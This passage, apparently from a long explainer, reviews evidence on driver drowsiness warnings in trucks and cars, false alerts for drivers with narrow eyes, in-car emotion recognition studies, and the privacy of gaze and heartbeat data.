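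The main cause was a design error. When the software could not find the driver's eyes, it counted them as closed, so PERCLOS rose whenever the driver checked a mirror or looked down at a logbook. A driver could also raise it by knocking the camera out of line while moving something in the cab. In 294 stretches of driving where researchers also measured eye closure by hand, the device's PERCLOS had almost no correlation with theirs (0.09).

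The human reviewers made mistakes too. In a quality check, an experienced colleague agreed with 98% of their "invalid" verdicts but only 52% of their "valid" ones, so a second person re-examined every alert that a reviewer had accepted. If the other 2% of "invalid" verdicts were wrong, the sample contained about 300 more correct alerts, and the valid share would still be under 7%. Nobody checked the stretches of driving without alerts, so the trial does not show how many drowsy episodes the device missed.

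The device rated drivers as slightly less drowsy with the alarm on, with an average PERCLOS 1.44 percentage points lower than in the weeks when the alarm was silent. But that measure included mirror glances. When researchers scored eye closure by hand at random moments, they found no significant change. Blanco and colleagues suggest that drivers may have shifted their posture or looked around less to avoid false alarms. Either change could lower the device's readings without making drivers more alert, and checking the mirrors less makes driving more dangerous.

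The rate of crashes, near-crashes and other conflicts did not differ significantly between drivers with and without warnings. Drivers also did not sleep significantly longer once the alarm was on (5.7 hours a day, compared with 5.5 before). The claim in the report's abstract that the device had an "overall positive impact on driver safety" is stronger than these results support.

Even correct warnings did not get drivers to take a break sooner. With the alarm on, drivers in the test group kept driving for an average of 66 minutes after a valid alert before taking a break of at least ten minutes. In their silent weeks, when the device recorded alerts without sounding them, the average was 59 minutes. The difference fell just short of statistical significance. In surveys, drivers said they had often responded to an alert by talking on the phone or opening a window.

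Drivers with the alarm on also had more valid alerts than the control group, though the difference was only a fraction of an alert per week. Blanco and colleagues wonder whether some drivers were relying on the device to tell them when to rest, in which case warnings might encourage tired people to keep driving. But the sensitivity settings alone could explain the difference. The device stayed at its lowest sensitivity for the control group, while drivers with the alarm on could choose the setting. About three-quarters of their valid alerts came at medium sensitivity, which gives the first tone at a lower PERCLOS and over a shorter window.

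### A commercial camera and a phone call to the employer

Seeing Machines, the Australian firm whose camera Cai and colleagues used on their test track, sells trucking companies a system that sounds an alarm and vibrates the seat if its software detects that the driver's eyes have closed for too long. The system also sends a clip to the firm's monitoring centre, where a reviewer watches three seconds of video and checks the truck's speed and location. If the reviewer confirms the event, the centre contacts the trucking company, which can phone the driver and recommend a break or send a replacement.

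Researchers at Monash University's Accident Research Centre studied what happened when an Australian freight company introduced this system in stages from 2011. The data covered 342 trucks, 79.8 million kilometres and about 1.1 million hours. In a confirmed fatigue event, the driver's eyes had been closed for at least 1.5 seconds and a reviewer had judged that fatigue was the cause.

| | Silent | Alarm in the cab | Alarm plus contact with the employer |
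|---|---|---|---|
| Trips with a confirmed fatigue event | 3.74% | 1.3% | 0.18% |
| Confirmed events per 1,000 hours | 56 | 17.9 | 1.3 |
| Change in the hourly rate, from the statistical model | – | −66% | −94% |
| Probability of an event within three hours | 8.5% | 2.8% | 0.3% |

The model accounts for repeated trips by the same truck. Measured by distance instead of hours, the reductions were 69% with the alarm and 95% with company feedback added, so the commonly quoted figures of about two-thirds and 95% match the data.

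A call that ends a trip also prevents later events on that trip, so the event rate could fall more than drowsiness did. But the share of trips with any event also fell by 95%, so this cannot be the main explanation. The system seems to have changed how drivers or their managers behaved before drivers closed their eyes.

The study cannot show how much of that change came from the phone calls, because the three stages followed one another and no group of trucks stayed silent throughout. The silent stage included only 16 trucks, but those same trucks later showed falls of 69% and 97%, so the growth of the fleet does not explain the result. The company already had an active safety programme and introduced new material on fatigue and health in 2011. The researchers did not know who was driving the 16 trucks and had no record of what managers did after a call.

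The study measured eye closure using the same device that sounded the alarm. It did not record crashes, near-crashes or lane departures. Detected events would also fall if drivers learned to sit where the camera had a poor view. Seeing Machines paid for the research, one of its employees extracted the data, and one of the researchers had joined the firm as a senior scientist in 2014. The researchers argue that the reviewers had little reason to hide events, since customers could watch the footage and the firm could be liable for a missed case.

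Human review filters out false alarms for the employer, but the driver still hears them because the alarm sounds before anyone has watched the clip. The published rates count only confirmed events, so they do not show how often false alarms woke managers or startled alert drivers. A 95% fall in fatigue events could occur with either a low or a high rate of false alarms in the cab.

An earlier study of the same technology, *Real-time feedback reduces the incidence of fatigue events in heavy vehicle fleets* (Lenné and Fitzharris, 2016), covered 49 trucks belonging to three South African companies. Over five months, alarms and feedback to the employer together cut confirmed fatigue events by 93%. The study introduced both at once, so it could not separate their effects.

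Reviewing clips on this scale takes a large operation. CILT New Zealand's *Driving safety into the future and tackling drowsy drivers* reports that the monitoring centre confirmed more than 15 fatigue events an hour in Australian and New Zealand fleets in 2022–23 and contacted fleet managers over 100,000 times. Private motorists have no such service, and a carmaker offering one would have to send video of its customers to strangers.

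### A randomised trial, and a wristband that missed most events

A more recent Australian project depends less on a manufacturer. The Australian Automobile Association's *Evaluation, validation, and comparison of fatigued driving monitoring technologies* describes a $1.1 million grant to Monash University, Central Queensland University and the Institute for Breathing and Sleep. The project included a randomised trial in which fleet drivers used a system with or without its alarms. Randomisation should make differences between companies, seasons or drivers affect both groups about equally.

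*The best safety systems to prevent driver fatigue* (2025), a summary by the Australian motoring organisation NRMA, gives the main results. Alarms from Guardian, the Seeing Machines system, were associated with 55% fewer fatigue events, 48% less hard braking and 34% less hard cornering. Alarms from the Optalert glasses cut critical drowsiness events by more than half and harsh braking by a similar amount. The cars' own lane departure warnings made no difference to drowsiness or dangerous driving.

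Optalert users also chose to nap more often, although nobody had told them how to manage their fatigue. This is the opposite of what Blanco and colleagues feared, and the evidence is better because the comparison was randomised. Guardian users had slightly more caffeine during their shifts and rated themselves slightly less sleepy at the end. But the NRMA summary does not give the number of drivers or the margins of error, so these percentages could be much less precise than they look.

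Harsh braking is a useful outcome because the eyelid sensor does not measure it, so drivers cannot lower the count by avoiding the camera. But people also brake hard because of traffic, speeding or phone use, and a drowsiness alarm should not prevent many of those events. A fall of about half therefore suggests that drivers became generally more careful, perhaps because a device was monitoring them. Guardian can also detect distraction, and this may have contributed to the fall.

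*The impact of heart rate-based drowsiness monitoring on adverse driving events* (Wolkow, Rajaratnam and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial in Malaysia that supports this interpretation. In the trial, 25 heavy-vehicle drivers were given a wristband that estimated drowsiness from their heart rate. It ran silently for four weeks and then gave alerts for 12. Another 34 drivers had no wristband, and the assignment was not random. Once the alerts were on, the wristband users' rate of harsh braking fell by 52%, and they rated themselves less sleepy.

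The wristband seemed to prevent harsh braking and acceleration, but it was poor at predicting them. In the silent weeks, its sensitivity to these events was 6.25%, or one event in 16, and its specificity was 98.8%. Most of the events probably had nothing to do with drowsiness, so this is not a fair measure of how well the wristband detects sleepy drivers. But a device that flags one event in 16 cannot halve the number of events just by warning drivers at the right moment. Wearing it may have reminded drivers to sleep more or drive more gently. That kind of effect may fade, and Wolkow and colleagues call for longer studies to find out. Shell's road safety programme funded the trial and several Shell employees co-wrote the paper, but Shell had no role in collecting or analysing the data.

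The Australian project also tested devices on a track, including the Driver Focus camera that Subaru builds into its cars. According to NRMA, the camera detected about 10% of severe driving impairment, defined as a near-crash, and missed all mild and moderate impairment. A near-crash was 16 times more likely when its alarm sounded, compared with 27 times for Guardian. Driver Focus had a false alarm rate of 33%, but NRMA does not explain whether this means that 33% of alarms were false or that alarms sounded in 33% of the periods when drivers were alert. A steering wheel that measures the heartbeat gave no fatigue alarms because it lost the signal as drivers kept moving their hands.

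These track results suggest that the truck findings may not apply to private cars. Guardian is a specialised product, and people check its alerts. The only factory-fitted camera in NRMA's account missed nine out of ten dangerous episodes.

### Do the warnings prevent crashes?

None of these trials shows that drowsiness warnings reduce crashes in trucks or private cars. The American researchers included crashes in their count of dangerous events and found no significant change in that count. The later studies used reasonable substitutes, such as eye closure or harsh braking, but a 95% fall in eye closures need not mean a 95% fall in sleep-related crashes. The few remaining events might be the most dangerous ones, or most of the events that disappeared might have happened on straight, empty roads.

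Crashes are too rare for most trials to show whether a warning system prevents them. If drowsiness causes 10% of crashes, close to the AAA Foundation's estimate from video, and a system prevents a quarter of those, total crashes would fall by 2.5%. Researchers would need about 25,000 crashes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that change at the usual significance level. If a car crashes once in 20 years on average, they would have to follow 500,000 cars with the system and 500,000 without it for a year.

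Large insurers have enough customers for a study of that size, but they would have to separate the effect of the drowsiness warning from that of other differences between newer and older cars. A car with a driver-facing camera usually also has automatic braking and lane-keeping, which prevent some of the same crashes. Its owner may also be older, richer or more cautious than the owner of a car without the camera. A convincing comparison would need otherwise identical cars, or a carmaker willing to turn on the warnings for a random half of its customers.

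The benefit is also likely to be smaller in private cars. A trucking company can change the roster, pay for a rest stop or send another driver. A commuter who gets a warning ten minutes from home is only advised to take a break, and the Monash researchers noted that it is hard to motivate such drivers to do so. They wrote that the technology's effectiveness outside company fleets still had to be established.

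Fleet managers also have little evidence for comparing products. For *Status of Driver State Monitoring Technologies and Validation Methods* (2025), Deans, Guy and colleagues interviewed suppliers and fleet operators for the British government. They reported that cameras had improved greatly in the previous two to three years. But the industry had not agreed on how to test systems added to existing trucks, and interviewees did not expect suitable standards within the next few years. Testing is difficult partly because the product often includes human reviewers and the employer's response, which a test of the camera alone leaves out.

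### Annoyance, trust and the off switch

Drivers in the American trial had higher hopes for the device at the start than at the end. Afterwards, they were generally neutral about whether it had made their driving safer, and most did not feel more alert at night when using it. They were reluctant to recommend it. Researchers had explained that the device would make mistakes around dawn and dusk, but many drivers still faulted it for the false alerts. These answers come from surveys of 48 of the 102 drivers, 33 of whom had used the alarm.

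The same drivers said they seldom ignored the device, and most kept relying on it despite the false alarms. But in the video, drivers mostly looked around, shifted in their seats or rubbed their faces in the five minutes after a valid alert, and they did so about as often when the alarm was silent as when they could hear it. Blanco and colleagues think drivers may have become used to the invalid alerts and stopped responding to the valid ones.

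Alarm fatigue of this kind is plausible when about 19 out of 20 alerts are wrong, but the trial does not prove it. Drivers may have believed the alarm and still carried on because they had a delivery to make or nowhere safe to park. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to vary the false alarm rate and measure how quickly drivers respond to correct warnings. In the trial's follow-up on opinions, drivers who disliked the device tended to have had a lower rate of valid alerts, which is consistent with alarm fatigue, but the comparison involved only a handful of people.

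Users of the newer systems are more positive. In the Australian trial, most Optalert users thought they had become better at recognising and managing fatigue. Guardian users worried less about privacy than they had expected to, but found the system more of a hindrance. Australia's truck regulator, the NHVR, reported from 28 interviews in 2023 that both operators and drivers believe the technology saves lives. Nine of the 16 transport companies had volunteered and the other seven had taken part in an earlier round, so firms that had tried the technology and given it up were probably under-represented.

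How an employer introduces the cameras also affects whether drivers accept them. The regulator's earlier report, NHVR's *Fatigue/Distraction Detection Technology Use in the Australian Road Freight Transport Sector*, advises companies to work with their drivers instead of just imposing the system. In South Africa, a researcher named Mouton began a study after haulage firms complained that their fatigue monitors were not giving the results they wanted. He told Freight News (*Driver fatigue demands multifaceted approach*) that the devices provide useful data but need to be combined with better scheduling and education.

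Drivers' opinions of "the camera" are often about something other than drowsiness warnings. The NHVR's interviews covered fatigue and distraction together, and distraction is much more common. In the Australian and New Zealand fleets that use Guardian, reviewers logged almost 60 distraction events an hour in 2022–23, about four times the number of fatigue events. A driver who is tired of alarms for glancing at a phone or a mirror may say in a survey that the monitoring system is annoying, even if its drowsiness warnings have always been correct. Speed warnings, which sound even more often in some cars, add to the confusion. Researchers have to ask about drowsiness warnings separately to learn what people think of them.

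The main risk of annoying drivers is that they will turn the system off. After simulator tests of several drowsiness products, a researcher told the trade magazine Work Truck that false alerts could have this effect. Truckers may not be able to turn off a system their employer installed, so fleet studies are a poor guide to how many private motorists would keep it on.

### Drivers with narrow eyes

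In July 2022, the Chinese blogger DerekTLM complained that his XPeng car kept treating him as inattentive because his eyes are small. He asked the company's chief executive whether people like him did not deserve to use its assisted driving function. The electric-car news site CnEVPost reports that the car had taken points off his safety score three times. XPeng gives each owner 100 points a year, and anyone who loses them all has to retake a safety test.

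The blogger complained that he had not been asleep, but the car had recorded these errors as "prolonged distraction" and "frequent distraction", so a count of false drowsiness alarms from its records would have missed his case. A narrow eye can look closed, and it can also hide the pupil, which the software needs to track where the driver is looking.

Chang Yan, a car reviewer with about 1.2 million followers, said that most camera-based systems failed on his face. Yicai Global's *Driver monitoring systems need to be optimized to detect small eyes* reports that he had trouble with cars from General Motors, Voyah and NIO, and that the Voyah blew cold air at him in winter to keep him awake. According to Pandaily's *Autonomous Driving System Misjudges Small Eyes for Sleepy Eyes*, his NIO ET7 classified him as tired and distracted as soon as he set off, so he turned the function off. He worried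 that this would eventually shut him out of advanced driving functions that depend on the camera. Notebookcheck's *Small-eyed electric car drivers suffer safety score deductions* reports that he had no such problem in his first Tesla with Autopilot, which checked for his hands on the steering wheel instead of monitoring his eyes.

XPeng's chief executive, He Xiaopeng, assigned an employee to the complaint about two hours after the post, according to the Shanghai news site Shine. Minutes later, the company confirmed that its engineers had received the request. NIO set up a working group. Both companies promised to look into the problem, but neither response shows that they solved it.

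Chang blamed systems that were developed in Europe and the United States for people with different faces. An engineer at one carmaker also told Yicai Global that the software probably failed to recognise some facial types. Foreign design cannot be the whole explanation, because XPeng, Voyah and NIO are Chinese brands. A fixed threshold that suits the average Chinese driver can still fail for someone with unusually narrow eyes, though a baseline set for each driver should correct most of this error.

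A Xiaomi owner named Li reported the same problem after 2022. He said his car sometimes gave him more than 20 alerts in a single trip, while his sister could drive it without any. A faulty camera is unlikely, since the car and software were the same and only the driver's face was different.

Such stories can't show how many people are affected. Only about 2.7% of new cars in China had driver monitoring in 2021, and an owner with 300,000 followers is much more likely to make the news than one with none. But the stories are real cases of false alerts clustering in certain drivers, which an average rate doesn't show. If one driver in 100 gets 20 false alerts an hour and the rest get none, the system would be unusable for that driver, yet its average in a fleet-wide test would be 0.2 an hour, well within the 0.5 that Euro NCAP suggests for drowsiness.

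Xiaomi's customer service called Li's alerts a normal response and told him he could disable the fatigue warning in the settings, according to MustShareNews' *AI mistakenly flags man in China for driving while fatigued*. ITC.ua's *Eyes too narrow* reports that support staff also warned that switching off the camera makes the car less safe.

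## Experiments on reading drivers' emotions

A camera that films the driver's face for signs of sleep can also supply images to software that estimates the driver's mood. Suppliers hope to use these estimates to calm angry drivers, simplify the dashboard for stressed ones and give voice assistants information about how the driver feels. Emotion is harder to detect than sleep because people close their eyes when they fall asleep, but no facial movement or bodily signal is unique to one emotion.

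### What the industry wants, and what it sells

In *Detecting Stress During Real-World Driving Tasks Using Physiological Sensors*, Healey and Picard (2005) suggested that when a driver is stressed, a car could send phone calls to voicemail, give only essential navigation prompts and turn the music down. In calm traffic, it could offer more entertainment. City planners could also combine many drivers' stress records to find the most stressful stretches of road.

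Smart Eye, a Swedish eye-tracking company, bought the emotion-recognition firm Affectiva in 2021. It advertises cabin software that can detect road rage and fear, and that carmakers can also use for market research, to see how people react to new features.

Public claims about driver monitoring are a poor guide to what cars on sale in 2025 and 2026 actually do, because an advertised function may not be in any car that people can buy. Smart Eye announced in September 2022 that more than a million cars used its driver monitoring, and by April 2023 it had won contracts with more than 19 manufacturers. Those totals cover driver monitoring as a whole, including eye and head tracking, so they don't identify any model that infers emotion. The Chinese carmaker SERES helped write *InCarEmo*, which describes emotion software meant to be small enough for a car's own computer, but the paper presents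 it as a research baseline and names no car that uses it.

### Two ways to label an emotion

Researchers can label an emotion with a name or with numbers. The usual names are anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. InCarEmo replaces disgust and fear with "anxious" and adds "neutral".

The main numerical scheme rates emotions on two scales, valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (calm to worked up). On scales from 1 to 9, a driver might rate a near miss at 2 for valence and 8 for arousal, and a dull traffic jam at 3 for both. Anger and fear are both unpleasant and highly arousing, so the two scales barely separate them. Some researchers add a third scale, dominance, for how much in control the person feels. The DEAP dataset, which *MVRS* (2025) describes, has all three ratings from 32 people who watched 40 music videos while sensors recorded their brain waves and other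 bodily signals.

Numerical ratings of emotion can record differences of degree, but researchers often convert them into categories. If they divide arousal at 5, ratings of 4.8 and 5.2 become "low" and "high", although the person may have felt much the same both times. Some projects collect both numerical and categorical labels, including *egoEMOTION* (2025), which did so for 43 people.

Many programs that label emotions from faces first measure individual movements, such as raised lip corners or lowered brows, and then combine them into a score for each emotion. Programs that use ECG or skin conductance summarise the signal over a period and learn which summaries go with which label. Both kinds learn to reproduce the labels in their training data. If those labels record what an actor was told to play or which road the driver was on, high accuracy doesn't show that the software has detected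 a feeling.

### Does a face reveal an emotion?

A program can use a scowl to identify anger only if angry people usually scowl (reliability), people seldom scowl for other reasons (specificity), and both are true across people and settings (generalisability). In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) applied their three criteria to the evidence for the six classic emotions. They concluded that none of the supposed expressions meets the criteria well enough to diagnose what a person feels.

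Barrett and colleagues base their assessment of reliability mainly on an analysis of 47 studies with 3,599 participants. People made the expected facial expression in about 19% of emotional episodes, with averages for individual emotions between 15% and 25%. The correlation between the strength of the expression and the measure of emotion was 0.32. Expressions accompanied emotions more often than chance, but a system that relied on the expected expression would miss about four episodes in five.

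Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) later found slightly weaker links in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* The average co-occurrence of an emotion and its predicted expression was 0.13 for complete expressions and 0.23 when partial ones also counted, and the correlation for intensity was 0.30. The link was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise.

*Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023) interprets the same numbers as evidence of a reliable link, because the association is up to 1.5 times the size of the average effect in social psychology. It also argues that Durán and Fernández-Dols left out studies that would have strengthened the link, including those that followed the same person through different emotions.

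The reply is more persuasive as an argument about psychology than about cars. A correlation of 0.30 is respectable for a theory of emotion, but it means that one measure accounts for only about 9% of the variation in the other. The objection about omitted studies matters more for cars, because a car could also compare its owner's face with how it looked on other days.

Researchers have studied specificity much less. Barrett and colleagues found that most experiments don't report how often people make the expected face without feeling the emotion. People scowl when they are confused or concentrating as well as when they are angry, so a scowling driver may just be concentrating. In two studies of judo winners, only 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 gave the smile with wrinkled eyes that psychologists often treat as a sign of real happiness. Interaction with an audience predicted this smile better than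 the winner's happiness did.

Even if drivers rarely scowl when they aren't angry, most detections of anger based on scowling could be false. Suppose a driver is angry in 100 of 10,000 minutes and scowls in 19% of those, the average from the review, and in 2% of the other minutes. The driver would scowl in 19 angry minutes and 198 others, so if a system treated every scowl as anger, about 9% of its detections would be correct. The 100 angry minutes and the 2% rate are invented for illustration.

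The strongest test of whether facial expressions of emotion generalise across cultures would be to film people in remote societies, with little exposure to Western films and pictures, while they feel emotions. Barrett and colleagues found no study that had measured facial movements in this way. When researchers asked students from Canada and Gabon, and from five countries in Asia and North America, to pose emotions, the poses for anger, fear and surprise were fairly similar. This shows that people share ideas about what an angry face looks like, but the poses often differed from the faces people make spontaneously.

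*Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Cowen and Keltner, 2020) provides better evidence of a worldwide pattern. The researchers used neural networks to find 16 expressions in 6 million videos from 144 countries. They found that 70% of the links between expressions and contexts, such as weddings or sports events, held across 12 world regions. The study did not measure what anyone felt, and a wedding guest may smile out of politeness.

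Still, the result suggests that a face is more informative when the software also has data about the situation. Barrett and colleagues accept that facial movements might become useful for diagnosis if researchers measured them together with their context. A car can record some of that context, such as hard braking, a horn or 20 minutes in a queue. A scowl just after another driver cuts in is more likely to indicate anger than one on an empty road at sunset.

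### Software and unrehearsed faces

Much of the confidence in emotion software comes from tests on actors. *Faking It Isn't Making It* (2025) argues that posed faces are exaggerated and that viewers do not see many of them as genuinely emotional. *Emotions Are Perceived Differently From Posed and Spontaneous Facial Expressions* (2025) found that people recognise negative emotions better than positive ones on posed faces, and the reverse on spontaneous ones. Tests on actors may therefore overstate how well people or software can recognise anger or fear in a real driver.

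*A Cross-Corpus Evaluation on Spontaneous and Dynamic Facial Expressions* (2026) tested AFFDEX, a commercial program sold by a company that Smart Eye now owns. The test was fairly demanding because it used 250 videos of spontaneous expressions from five collections, balanced by sex and emotion. Most of the people in the videos had been watching emotional film clips. AFFDEX identified the intended emotion in 34.4% of cases, compared with 20% for guessing.

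| Intended emotion | Correctly identified |
|---|---|
| Happiness | 94% |
| Surprise | 24% |
| Disgust | 24% |
| Fear | 16% |
| Sadness | 14% |

AFFDEX did better than guessing overall only because of happy faces, as its accuracy for the other four emotions averaged 19.5%. It also labelled 85 of the 200 clips of other emotions "happiness", including more than half of those meant to show fear or disgust, so only 36% of its "happiness" results were correct. The program's happiness score depends mostly on raised lip corners, and people also smile when they are nervous, embarrassed or amused by something disgusting.

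Some of these errors may be in the labels, because a person who laughs at a frightening film may not be frightened. The researchers also averaged the scores over each clip, some of which lasted two minutes, and averaging can hide a brief expression. Neither problem explains why AFFDEX was right for 40% of the men's clips but only 29% of the women's.

The researchers had to leave out anger because the collections contained too few examples, so the test gives no accuracy figure for the emotion that matters most to road safety. None of the people were driving, and a driver's face also moves when talking, squinting and checking mirrors.

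### Healey and Picard's drives around Boston

In the best-known study of drivers' stress, Healey and Picard recorded people driving on real roads, using sensors for heart activity, breathing, shoulder muscle activity and skin conductance on the hand and foot. Three people drove the route seven times each and the other six drove it once, and 24 of the 27 drives had complete data. Each drive began and ended with 15 minutes of rest in a garage. In between, the driver went along a busy city street, out to a highway and back.

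Healey and Picard took 112 five-minute segments and labelled rest as low stress, highway driving as medium and city driving as high. For each segment they calculated 22 measurements, such as average heart rate and the number of sudden rises in skin conductance. Their program combined these into the two numbers that best separated the three groups, then assigned each segment to the group it fitted best. It misclassified three segments, for a reported accuracy of 97.4%.

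The labels were based on what the driver was doing in each segment, not how the driver felt. In questionnaires, drivers rated the city as the most stressful part and rest as the least, so the labels were reasonable on average. But during the rests, drivers sat in a parked car with their eyes closed, so the program's perfect score at separating rest from driving is little evidence that it can detect emotion. Telling highway from city is harder, and the program got 73 of those 76 segments right, but a satellite navigation system could also tell them apart, with no physical contact with the driver.

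The program also had information that it would lack in a new car. Healey and Picard tested one segment at a time and trained on the other 111, which included data from the same people and often from the same drive, so the 97.4% is not a result for unseen drivers. They also adjusted the heart, breathing and muscle signals by subtracting each driver's average during the first rest. A segment from that rest would end up close to zero, which makes it easy to recognise.

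*SmartCar* (Healey and Picard, 2000) grouped 15 events on a similar route into four stress levels using drivers' questionnaires. In related work from the same project, accuracy fell from 96% with labels based on driving conditions to 89% with labels based on questionnaires. The lower figure is still high, though questionnaires filled in after a drive can't capture every change in feeling during it.

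In a second analysis, two people watched videos of 16 drives and counted possible signs of stress in each second, including stops, turns, bumps, head movements and changes of gaze. Skin conductance correlated most strongly with this count, followed by heart measures. In one drive, the correlation was 0.47 for skin conductance and 0.30 for heart rate. But most of these signs are movements or road events, and turning the wheel can disturb a sensor on the hand, so part of the correlation may reflect the work of driving.

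One driver became agitated during the final rest because they urgently needed the toilet. The three-level labels classed that period as low stress, while the second analysis recorded the agitation. This supports measuring the driver instead of the road. It also shows that a stress reading reveals little about the cause of the stress, since a car that muted the navigation in response would not have helped this driver.

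Other researchers can download the recordings but not the stress ratings (Healey, 2008, *Stress Recognition in Automobile Drivers*). Anyone who trains a stress detector on the public data therefore has to make new labels, most easily from the known order of rest, city driving and highway driving.

### Stress in drivers the model has never met

Valergaki, Nicodemou and colleagues (2026) used stricter testing in a newer simulator study, *Combining Facial Videos and Biosignals for Stress Estimation During Driving*. They trained models on some drivers and tested them on others, using nine-second windows of data. The researchers converted infrared video into 56 numbers describing expression and the position of the head and jaw. They also measured heart rate, breathing rate and sweat around the nose.

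| Input | Accuracy on unseen drivers |
|---|---|
| Body signals | 51% |
| Body signals and gaze | 59% |
| Face | 84% |
| Face and gaze | 86% |
| Face and body signals | 87% |

Body signals alone did no better than chance, although heart rate, breathing and sweating all differed clearly between stressful and normal drives when averaged over many people. An average can reveal a small, consistent change that nobody could detect in nine seconds of one stranger's heartbeat. Healey and Picard's five-minute segments gave their program far more data, and it also had earlier data from the same driver.

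The face result is less impressive than it looks because "stress" meant the parts of the drive in which people were texting. People who text look down, tilt their heads and perhaps move their lips, and the model relied most on head position and the lower face, so it may be a good detector of texting instead. To show that it detects stress, researchers would have to test it on people who are stressed but looking at the road, or texting without pressure.

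The benefit of adding body signals is also uncertain, because it raised accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points while the combined model's results varied by about five points between groups of test drivers. The face model also compared each drive with a normal drive by the same person, so a car using this method would first need a recording of its owner in a calm state.

### Acted emotions in parked cars

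InCarEmo is one of the few driver datasets that include speech. The Driver Monitoring Dataset has no emotion labels, and others, such as KMU-FED and On-Road DFE, label drivers' emotions but contain no conversations. GPT-4o wrote roughly 2,000 dialogues for InCarEmo on traffic, trip plans and similar subjects, and 25 people acted them out in parked cars after some performance training. The dataset has 3,600 clips averaging 7.5 seconds.

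The researchers' model, CAMEL, classified emotions into six categories. They used 80% of the data for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for testing, with no person's data in more than one set.

| Input | Accuracy, original Chinese | Accuracy, English version |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 42% | 52% |
| Face | 71% | 73% |
| Voice | 74% | 48% |
| Face and voice | 81% | 69% |
| Face, voice and words | 82% | 78% |

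Voice was the most accurate single source in the Chinese version, and adding it to the face improved accuracy by ten points. This could help improve voice assistants, since the driver is already talking to them. If an angry driver stays silent, however, the system has only the face to analyze. Voice was less accurate in the English version, but this result is hard to interpret because the researchers used computer-generated English speech, which may have lost some of the emotion.

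These results are for unseen people, but a tenth of 25 participants is only two or three. The participants were also trying to make the intended emotion clear, and the researchers re-recorded any clip whose expression did not match its label. The dataset therefore leaves out the mismatches between face and feeling that caused so many problems for AFFDEX. The 82% measures how well CAMEL recognises clear, acted expressions from new people, and is weak evidence of how well it would recognise irritation that a driver is hiding from a passenger.

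GPT-4o reached 76% from the pictures and words without any training on the dataset, so a newer general model might well beat CAMEL. But the labels in InCarEmo describe acted emotions, so even a perfect score would show only that a model can recognise acting.

### Why arousal is easier to detect than anger

Anger, fear and excitement all activate the sympathetic nervous system. A skin sensor can measure the effect, but the reading does not show whether the cause was a rude driver, a narrow bridge or a goal on the radio. Barrett and colleagues conclude from many studies that such bodily changes do not reliably and specifically distinguish one emotion from another.

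Healey and Picard defined stress as an unpleasant state caused mainly by a heavier workload, but their sensors could not measure whether drivers found the experience unpleasant. It was plausible to assume they did on this route, because few people enjoy stop-and-go traffic with pedestrians stepping into the road, but on an ordinary trip a driver singing loudly could produce the same readings.

Distinguishing pleasant from unpleasant arousal requires other evidence, such as the face, the voice or the traffic, and each can mislead. A smile is the easiest expression to detect, but AFFDEX's false results show that smiles do not reliably indicate pleasure. Naming the emotion requires getting the arousal, the pleasantness and the cause right, so errors accumulate. Even arousal, the easiest of the three to detect, is difficult, as the 51% result for unseen drivers shows.

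### Would it make driving safer?

Strong emotion seems to be associated with crashes. Using video of everyday driving, Dingus and colleagues estimated in 2016 that the odds of a crash were 9.8 times as high when a driver was visibly angry, sad, crying or agitated as when the driver was alert, sober and attentive. Drivers were visibly emotional for only 0.22% of driving time, so if emotion caused all the extra risk, removing it would prevent about 2% of crashes. The true figure could be lower, because an argument with a passenger distracts a driver as well as upsetting them, or higher, because people reviewing video miss anger that doesn't show.

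Arousal alone is a weaker warning sign. Pavlidis and colleagues, who helped create the simulator recordings that Valergaki and colleagues used, reported in 2016 that drivers became more aroused and steered more under every kind of stress in the experiment. Yet drivers stressed by emotional questions or mental puzzles often strayed less from their lane than in normal driving. They strayed more when the task included texting. A car that warned every aroused driver would have warned many who were keeping their lane well. But lane position doesn't measure speeding or tailgating, which are more obvious risks with an angry driver.

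There is even less evidence that a car can use such readings to help the driver. Healey and Picard cite a simulator study in which a program monitored people's workload while they did several of the tasks that pilots face. When it detected a high load, it switched off two of the tasks, and errors fell by 33%. But fewer tasks should mean fewer errors whatever the person feels, and a car can't remove the work of dealing with traffic. The closest it can come is to hold phone calls or simplify the display. Healey and Picard proposed comparing drivers with and without such an aid, but their own study only measured stress.

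Timing also limits how a car can respond. Healey and Picard expected their method to lag one to three minutes behind the driver's state, which is too slow for an outburst at a junction but fast enough to adapt to a long spell in heavy traffic. The car could then turn the music down or delay a call, which does little harm if the reading is wrong. It may not need to read emotion to do this, since it can already detect dense traffic and could delay calls for every driver.

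## What privacy protections cost in accuracy

The recordings that a system uses to detect sleepiness or anger also contain information it doesn't need. Engineers can limit what a car collects, keeps or sends, but some of these limits make detection worse.

### What the signals reveal

Video reveals the most personal information. A picture of the cabin can identify the driver, indicate their age and sex, and show passengers who never agreed to monitoring. Software can estimate age, sex and race automatically, and researchers use it to check how much of this information remains after a face is disguised, according to *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey of disguise methods.

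Gaze data can show what holds a driver's attention. In *Driver Gaze Target Identification via Gaze Estimation and Structured Driving Scene Understanding*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined a cabin camera with one facing the road to identify what the driver was looking at. On one driving dataset, after calibration for each recording, the system was right 80% of the time for objects relevant to driving and 86% for the road. If engineers extended it to recognize shops and advertisements, months of gaze data could show what interests the driver. Doctors also examine eye movements for signs of neurological disease, so a long gaze record may contain clues about the driver's health.

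An ECG can show irregular heart rhythms that point to disease, and its shape also differs between people. *Icentia11K* (2019) presents a heartbeat dataset for studying such rhythms. It acknowledges that someone might use the heartbeats to re-identify the anonymous patients.

### Is a heartbeat more private than a face?

Wang and colleagues write that monitoring drowsiness through body signals can protect privacy better than a camera, but they did not test this. Chikwetu, Miao and colleagues (2023), in *Does deidentification of data from wearable devices give us a false sense*, reviewed 72 studies that recognised people from wearable sensors. The studies typically identified 86% to 100% of people correctly, and as little as 1 to 300 seconds of data was enough. But most of the groups had fewer than 100 people, and the researchers already had a list of everyone in them, which makes the task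 much easier than identifying a stranger from their heartbeat.

Identification also works less well in daily life. For *Heartbeats in the Wild*, Lehmann (2020) recorded 20 people with a chest tracker for a week and found equal error rates of 9% to 22%, meaning the program rejected the right person as often as it accepted the wrong one. At 9%, comparing one driver's heartbeat with those of 1,000 other people would give about 90 false matches. Such a program couldn't pick one driver out of a city's population, but it could probably tell which member of a household was driving.

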